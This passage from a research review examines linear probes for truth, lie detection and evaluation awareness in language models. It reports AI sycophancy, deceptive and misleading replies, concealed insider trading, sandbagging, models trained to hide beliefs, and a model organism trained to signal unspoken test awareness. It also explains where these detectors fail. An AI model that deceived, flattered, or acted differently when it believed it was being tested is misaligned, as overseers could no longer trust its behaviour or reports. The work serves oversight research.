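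A sentence's probability also correlates with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others. "France" is the most probable country after "Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for Marks and Tegmark's city sentences and −0.63 for the negated versions. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. Truth probes fitted to sentences and their opposites transferred to negated sentences on other topics, so they were detecting something other than probability.

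Bürger and colleagues put the two rules into an equation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation for a sentence as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the dataset, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses with polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated). Affirmative sentences always have p = 1, so true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P. Negated sentences differ along t_G − t_P instead. If a difference-in-means probe learns t_G + t_P from affirmative sentences, the gap between its scores for true and false negated sentences is proportional to

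(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The outcome therefore depends on which direction is longer. Suppose μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A true affirmative sentence lies at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2), so the probe points along (1, 2). A true negated sentence lies at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores 3, so the probe misclassifies every negated sentence. If t_P is instead (0, 1), true and false negated sentences both score 0. If t_P is (0, 0.5), the probe classifies every negated sentence correctly.

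In all three cases, the first coordinate alone would classify every sentence correctly. A probe's failure to transfer does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction, because the probe may have mixed that direction with another one.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions from affirmative and negated sentences on all but one topic, then tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction was accurate on both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative sentences but almost always wrong on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the data used to fit it.

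Levinstein and Herrmann had less success when they added negated sentences about companies to their fitting data. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. But they added just 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so their probes could still fit the data well without learning a rule that worked for both. They also used small neural networks instead of linear probes.

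### From association to truth across layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Six of their nine tasks were about the locations of cities (F0 to F5), and the other three were about arithmetic (A1 to A3).

| Task | What a reader must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
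| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts | Both Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Check two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Make two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, and so on. |
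| A1 | Do one operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | Do two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Do three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted to F0 were almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. The probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on F1, so they ranked nearly every false negated sentence above nearly every true one. From the middle layers on, the probes also worked on F1.

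The equation from Bürger and colleagues accounts for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction explained only about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so they may have found two directions of similar strength because they looked midway through the computation. Marks and Tegmark saw signs of the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for city sentences and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

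At layer 4, the probe mostly detects whether a city and a country go together, and the model has not yet combined this with "not". An almost perfect score at that layer is therefore misleading about grain. Depth does not explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used layer 52, layer 56 and the last layer of a 60-layer model.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Truth probes transferred more easily between subjects than between levels of difficulty. At layer 25, a probe fitted to single sums (A1) had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city tasks F0 to F2. The same probe did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three. A probe fitted to sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

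Probe performance fell similarly when the task required counting. Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted to and tested on F3 scored almost perfectly, but a model can solve F3 by checking both cities without counting. The F3 probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, whereas a probe fitted to F4 reached 0.82. In the difficulty tests, most of the drop came as soon as the list had three cities.

The score of 0.82 shows that the activations contain some information about whether the longer counts are correct, and the F3 probe misses most of it. The low scores for hard arithmetic are more difficult to interpret. Poulis and colleagues labelled statements by the correct answer and did not check whether the models could work it out. If a model cannot do a sum, its activations cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, even if it has a general category for statements it represents as true. The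 harder statements are also longer, which may affect the probes.

The truth directions that probes find also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple city tasks, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those found without the prompt. Transfer often improved; the A2 probe, which had performed weakly on F0 to F2, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them. The question alone barely changed the directions, and a meaningless sentence followed by "Answer:" did not improve transfer. The combination may lead the model to prepare a verdict, which would be easier for a probe to read than a truth value computed incidentally. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes fitted to the counting tasks.

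### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of statements. They built datasets for definitional truth ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical truth ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical truth, fictional truth ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical truth (whether an action described as wrong is in fact wrong). In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted to any one of the five types worked well on the others. For example, the probe for definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

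They also studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They recorded the model's answer to a multiple-choice science question, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. In the honest comparison cases, the same expert asked the same question but preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both sets, so agreement alone could not distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

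For "expectation-inverted" lying, Ying and colleagues used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Because the user then expects false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies. Literal truth and compliance with the user's expectations normally go together, and this setup separates them.

Probes fitted to the five truth types had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. On inverted lying, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for meeting expectations near 1, so these probes followed neither property consistently. The probe fitted to inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is far enough below chance to suggest that it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

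One theory of how truth directions arise could explain some of this. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict text, and a linear truth direction emerged. A direction learned this way might partly track whether a passage is reliable, in which case telling the model in the prompt that the speaker is dishonest would disturb it.

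A probe could also produce the sycophancy result by detecting disagreement between the user and the model, without detecting lies. In every lying case, the user had proposed an answer that differed from the model's own, and in every honest case the two answers matched. Adding cases in which the user disagrees and the model keeps its answer would distinguish the two explanations.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes fitted to the four non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and those truth types may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in two Qwen models the separation appeared only when the researchers constrained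 the probes more strongly.

### Measuring how similar two probes are

Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their weight vectors, usually measured by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. But a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Two probes can differ greatly along the directions with little variation and still classify inputs the same way.

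Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it. For probe weights w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

For example, let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. Now suppose the data has variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The Mahalanobis cosine is then (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes would mostly rank the test items similarly, because the items hardly differ along the axis on which the probes disagree.

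The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in a transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most pairs of truth probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, even when one transferred very well to the other's domain. The near right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured between prompts may therefore exaggerate the difference, although some of their probes did perform worse when the prompt changed.

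The R² is high because, if one probe works well in the test domain, any other probe whose scores closely match its scores there must also work well. The calculation requires activations from the test domain and a probe fitted there, so it cannot predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

### Joint probes and sums of directions

Ying and colleagues also fitted a single probe to all their domains together, including the two kinds of lying. It did about as well in each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that domain-general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails. This is correct if "domain-general direction" means a direction that separates true from false in every domain, but the existence of such a direction does not show that the model has one general category of truth.

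Consider a model that represents truth along three unrelated directions, one for each of three domains.

| Domain | True statement | False statement | Scores from the joint probe (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Fiction | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 1 and −1 |

The geography probe is (1, 0, 0), which gives every statement about arithmetic or fiction a score of 0. Transfer between any two domains is therefore at chance. Yet the sum of the three directions, (1, 1, 1), classifies every statement correctly, because the researcher has combined three local distinctions that the model makes separately.

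Leaving a domain out of the fitting data distinguishes a shared truth direction from separate directions for each domain. If the directions are separate, a joint probe fitted to geography and arithmetic alone is (1, 1, 0), and it gives both true and false statements about fiction a score of 0. If the model used a shared direction, a probe fitted to those two domains could also separate true from false statements about fiction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie detectors in a similar way, scoring each probe on types of lie that were not in its fitting data.

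The example fits the lying results better than the results for the five truth types. A probe fitted only to definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. A sum of unrelated directions cannot explain this, because the probe was fitted without any data from which it could learn a separate direction for empirical facts. The two domains must share something, either truth or some confound. Transfer to and from sycophantic lying was weak, so the joint probe could have succeeded there by adding a separate direction.

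Ying and colleagues looked for general and local directions with a two-stage procedure based on iterative null space projection, the repeated-deletion method that researchers had used to remove part-of-speech information from BERT.

1. They fitted a probe to all the domains together, deleted its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated the process. They then did the same for directions shared by smaller groups of domains.
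2. They fitted new probes to each domain separately, again deleting each direction before looking for the next.

The joint probes in the first stage remained accurate across domains for at least five rounds. The first joint probe's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about concealed insider trading. After the shared directions were gone, the separate probes were still accurate in their own domains but close to chance in most others.

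This shows that the same activations contain directions that generalize to very different degrees, but the general ones could still be sums of domain-specific directions. In the three-domain example, deleting the direction (1, 1, 1) leaves the true statements at (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These add up to zero, so no direction can give all three a positive score, and a second joint probe would fail. But if each domain had five separate directions, the researcher could add them up in five ways to get five joint probes at right angles to one another.

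The local directions are also ambiguous. Ying and colleagues used a language model to write most of their statements, which they acknowledge may have introduced spurious features. A direction that separates true from false only among fictional statements might represent fictional truth, or just a pattern in how the language model made fictional statements false.

In a separate experiment, they used LEACE to erase the information that predicts one truth type, then fitted new probes. Probes for the other types remained perfect in their own domains. They still transferred to some domains but failed completely on others, depending on which type the researchers had erased. A mathematical model of these results assigned most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. This suggests overlapping categories rather than one general category or a fully separate one for each domain.

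### Steering with truth directions

Marks and Tegmark tested whether shifting LLaMA-2-13B's activations along a truth direction affects its behaviour. They took the direction from affirmative and negated sentences about cities, then applied the shift while the model labelled translations of Spanish words as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. The shift towards "true" scored 0.85 and the opposite shift scored 0.97.

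This is strong evidence that the direction affects true/false judgments on a different topic. It is weaker evidence about grain, because a direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. All the test sentences were affirmative, and their truth correlated with their probability at 0.95. Repeating the experiment on negated sentences would separate truth from probability.

Ying and colleagues instead tested whether steering helped Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering along domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These changes are small, since the first raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one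 by about 5% and the second lowers them by about 7%.

Most of the domain-specific directions came from factual datasets, which gave them an advantage on factual questions. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic from honest answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the gap even more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of local ones, and that only the local ones affect the model's output. If so, the general direction could still help detect lies. Representations of relations between words can also be general without influencing behaviour.

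### False statements and deception

People can deceive without saying anything false. When a lawyer asked the businessman Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether truth probes would detect such replies.

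Berger wrote an honest reply, a lie and a misleading but not false reply to each of 97 questions. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading reply was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Some models distinguished the three types in their behaviour. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading reply 74 times out of 97 when told to deceive without lying, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

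Berger then fitted some truth probes to plain statements and others to the same statements given as replies in a short dialogue. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply that the probes classified as false.

| Model | Fitted and tested on | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
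| Gemma 2 9B | Plain statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Plain statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

With plain statements, the probes detected most lies but only about half of the misleading replies. With dialogues, they detected more of the misleading replies and wrongly flagged fewer honest ones. The results for Mistral are less reliable because its probes were only 61 to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

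Berger suggests that dialogues make false statements recognisable as deceptive, so the probes detect something closer to deception. But the misleading replies also tend not to answer the question, as the hippopotamus example shows. A probe fitted to dialogues might instead detect whether a reply gives the correct answer, which neither lies nor misleading replies do. Harmless replies that are true but irrelevant would test this, because only a probe for correct answers should class them with the lies.

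### Improving transfer between kinds of deception

Several studies have tried to make deception probes work on new kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe to role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets in which an AI stock trader may conceal insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

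Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. They chose these directions using labelled examples from the new dataset, but still set the probe's weights using only the role-playing data. With about 15 directions for each dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe had therefore failed even though the role-playing data contained enough information to set the weights of a probe that worked.

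Researchers cannot use labels from the test domain to choose directions for an unknown kind of deception. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from the examples at its two extremes and judge how well the direction would generalise. Probes using the 19 highest-rated directions reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove these directions while the probed model ran, so the results do not show whether that model uses them to deceive.

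Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for better directions by asking Llama 3.2 3B to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the averages varied most. Probes restricted to these directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were fitted to. One would expect this if the restriction removes features that are useful in only one dataset.

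They did the same for sycophancy, using characters such as a flatterer and a critic. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and transfer was good within each group but poor between them. The label "sycophancy" may therefore cover two distinctions that the model makes separately. The deception datasets showed no such clear division.

Even perfect transfer between subjects may not show that a probe detects deception. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fitted probes to lies about geography, science or history in Qwen2.5 1.5B and tested each on the other two subjects. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have detected this difference in prompts instead of deception.

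Nyoma later tested probes on a different kind of prompt, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC fell but was still 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families, so the original template does not explain all the transfer. Prompt length may still explain some of the transfer between families. When Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, though the filler text may have affected Phi-3 unusually strongly. Steering Qwen along the deception direction did not produce a plausible lie for any of eight facts.

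In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to lie or gave it a role that encouraged lying. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. All four detectors got better at detecting prompted lies as model capability increased, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the specially trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities became much less accurate. The fourth detector, which used the models' written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The comparison partly favours this detector, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

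## Being tested or being used

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Several groups have therefore looked for a direction that separates evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. They interpret this direction as the model's recognition that it is being tested, which they call *evaluation awareness*.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that separates testing from deployment (ordinary use). They paired each of 203 questions, most of them asking whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, with two opposite answers and recorded the activation at each answer. They defined the direction as the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. They then took 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset,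 half labelled as testing and half as deployment, and averaged each prompt's position along the direction over all its tokens. At the best layer, this average separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length.

However, a direction derived from questions unrelated to testing, about whether plain factual statements are true, reached 0.795. The two groups of prompts may differ in ways that let many directions separate them. Benchmark questions tend to follow a fixed format, often with lettered options, while chatbot users write loose requests. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

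Other researchers used the same method to compare models and got conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no consistent rise. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it rose and fell.

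### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the origin and format of prompts separately and trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on length-matched benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, so each origin always had the same format. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt in the table. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

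| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, science and maths questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Use | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

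The standard probe followed format in both cases where format and origin conflicted. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on the probe's output, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Devbunova concludes that standard probes do not reliably separate evaluation context from prompt structure, but does not conclude that models lack a representation of being tested.

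The experiment shows what the standard probe detects, but its labels are a poor guide to what a model could recognise. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign that it came from a test, and a user request rewritten with four lettered options looks like an exam question to anyone who sees only the prompt. A model that was good at recognising tests might well disagree with the labels in the same cases as the standard probe.

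The paired probe's success is also hard to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. For instance, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rewritten requests, and a probe could distinguish them from real benchmark questions by their style. When Devbunova tried the probe on two new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified none of the prompts as evaluation. Those prompts are mostly harmful requests that a real user might send, so this result is weak evidence against the probe, but it doesn't support the idea that the probe had learned a general category.

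Devbunova tested only one fairly small model. The balance between the two cues may change with model size, as *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

To avoid differences in format, a researcher can put the same task after two different introductions, one describing a test and the other describing ordinary use, but the researcher still has to choose the wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and took the difference in means as the direction. The task text was byte-for-byte identical within each pair.

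Noël scored every direction on the 400 prompts that the earlier studies had used. The score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer:

score = max over layers |AUROC − 0.5|

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three pairs used the same evaluation framing, which described a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differed only in the deployment framing. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

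| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using the third would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Both earlier groups' published correlations fall within the range Noël found, so differences in wording alone could explain their disagreement, although the groups also studied different models.

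Correlations over four models are often large by chance. To check for this, Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts, and the 36 slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78. The trends therefore depend mainly on the framing, not on which prompts were in the test set. Four models are still few, but the correlations also varied in sign in two other families, ranging from −0.62 to +1.00 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 in OLMo-2, though most were positive in both.

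The directions also differed between pairs of framings, with an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, and a direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. These cosines are so high because the task text is the same on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels out. The subtraction leaves every difference between the two introductions, including whether the model is an agent or a chat assistant as well as whether it is being tested.

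A cosine of 0.37 is still far above that of unrelated directions, which would be close to 0 in a space with so many dimensions. Noël attributes 27% of the variation to a component common to all the pairs, 40% to the choice of evaluation framing and 32% to the choice of deployment framing. If these components are unrelated, two pairs with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27, two with the same deployment framing about 0.59, and two with the same evaluation framing about 0.67. Averaging over all such combinations gives the observed 0.37. The common component could represent being tested, or something else that all the evaluation framings share, such as the mention of people watching.

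### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël analysed the scores with *generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how someone takes them. An essay mark, for example, depends on the question and the examiner as well as the student. In the theory, the student is the object of measurement, and the question and the examiner are *facets*. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variance in the marks comes from each of these and from their combinations. Noël's object of measurement is the model, and the main facets are the pair of framings and the set of test prompts.

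In the four Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8% of the variance in the score came from the model. Four models from one family may not differ much, which would make this share small under any method. Even so, the published scores for these models span 0.102, while their scores averaged over the 36 pairs span only 0.023, so much of the published difference may come from the prompts. The model's share was larger in the other two families, at 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2.

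The *generalizability coefficient* measures how far a set of scores can be trusted to rank the models. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally ask for 0.80. For k pairs of framings and n blocks of test prompts it is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models. σ²_mw is the interaction between models and framings, meaning the extent to which some framings favour one model and others another. σ²_mi is the interaction between models and test prompts, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. The formula omits any effect that a framing has equally on every model's score, because it doesn't change the ranking.

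Noël's test set had four blocks of 100 prompts. With σ²_m set to 1, values of about 46 for σ²_mw, 3.4 for σ²_mi and 33 for σ²_res reproduce the coefficients Noël reports for one pair and for the two limiting cases.

| Pairs of framings (k) | Blocks of test prompts (n) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/(1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8.25) ≈ 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1/(1 + 46) ≈ 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/(1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.83) ≈ 0.14 |
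| Unlimited | 4 | 1/(1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54 |

Adding test prompts barely helps because it doesn't reduce the 46. It gives a more precise ranking of the models under one framing, but the ranking changes with the framing. In the earlier table, the smallest model ranks first with the private chat, the 3B model with the application and the largest with the agent. Adding framings divides the 46, and once there are many framings, adding test prompts becomes worthwhile too.

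With 400 test prompts, no number of framings would bring these four models to 0.80. Noël calculates that about nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores do. These figures are rough because they are based on four models and on framings that Noël designed rather than sampled from other researchers' work. In all three families, though, the interaction between models and framings accounted for more variance than the models did.

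Details that the published descriptions leave open also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that fit those descriptions but differ in matters such as which layers count and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

### Directions with no information about testing

A score based on the best layer and on distance from 0.5 is almost never zero, even for a meaningless direction. Some of the few dozen layers will separate the prompts by luck, and this raises the score whichever group comes out higher. Noël therefore measured what a direction with no information about testing would score.

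Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give a probe random labels to learn, but a difference in means involves no fitting, so Noël randomised the subtraction instead. For each of the roughly 200 questions in the set that Manek had released, let a be the activation for one answer and b the activation for the other. The control direction is

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. The published direction is the same sum with every s_i equal to +1. Random signs cancel whatever the differences have in common, including anything about being tested, and leave the rest of the procedure as it was.

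Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt layouts, the control directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. One model beat its controls by two standard deviations with the first layout, and two other models did so with the second.

Meaningless directions do well because the two groups of prompts differ so much. The testing prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions about situations a model might face, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated ordinary use. Researchers still build probes from these prompts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level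 Intervention* (2026) does so but balances the answer letters, which keeps the probe from relying on "A" or "B" but doesn't remove the difference in vocabulary.

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Subtracting the score gained by picking the best layer lowered the correlation with model size from 0.60 to 0.56. The random-sign control would be a stronger test, but Noël did not run it on Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models.

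### Matched pairs

Noël presents these results as a criticism of the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, argue that choosing better prompts avoids much of the problem. They took 16 pairs of short sentences from earlier work, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They computed their direction as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token.

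The researchers consider it unlikely that the direction captures unrelated features, because each pair matches in style, length and topic. In six models from four families, the direction separated prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Matching answers part of Devbunova's objection. The sentences that define the direction hardly differ in prompt length or in their use of lettered options, so the direction cannot have picked up either feature from them. Using 16 wordings also reduces the influence of any single wording, which is the remedy Noël recommends, although all 16 are variations on the same kind of brief announcement.

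The deployment and evaluation sentences differ in more than whether they describe a test. The deployment sentences repeatedly mention people and use the word "real", while the evaluation sentences mention AI evaluators, experts and, in one case, a "fake scenario". The direction could therefore separate human from artificial, or genuine from staged. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role in an invented situation, so a direction for staged situations would also distinguish them from real user requests. Sentence pairs that contrast a human examiner with an AI customer would help separate these possibilities.

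Matching the sentences also doesn't remove differences between the prompts used for scoring. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and user prompts differ in topic, style and length. A direction can respond to these differences even if it came from perfectly matched pairs, just as Noël's random-sign directions did. Heidari and colleagues' control, in which random directions averaged an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer, does not rule this out. A random direction is as likely to score above 0.5 as below it, so the average would be near 0.5 even if individual directions often scored far from it. Noël's control avoids this problem by counting deviations above or below 0.5 as success, as the published scores do.

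The result for Nemotron 49B, one of the six models, is a more specific reason for doubt. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, the direction separated MASK from user prompts with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the MASK prompts tended to fall on the "real user" side, the reverse of two other benchmarks. A direction that represented being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side.

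Heidari and colleagues compared the direction's scores with how often the models mentioned being tested. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation at any layer was below that of random directions. At least 93.9% of the responses contained no such mention, so there was little for any direction to predict. They also steered four of the models towards "evaluator". Three mentioned evaluation more, and in one of these the average rating for such mentions rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the fourth, Qwen3 32B, the effect was irregular across layers, and many settings produced empty responses. The direction is therefore connected to the topic of evaluation, but the models may not use it to recognise a test.

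### A label for each prompt

All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, so the labels don't show whether the model took the prompt for a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) obtained labels from the model itself. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model further to add the symbol to its answers without discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

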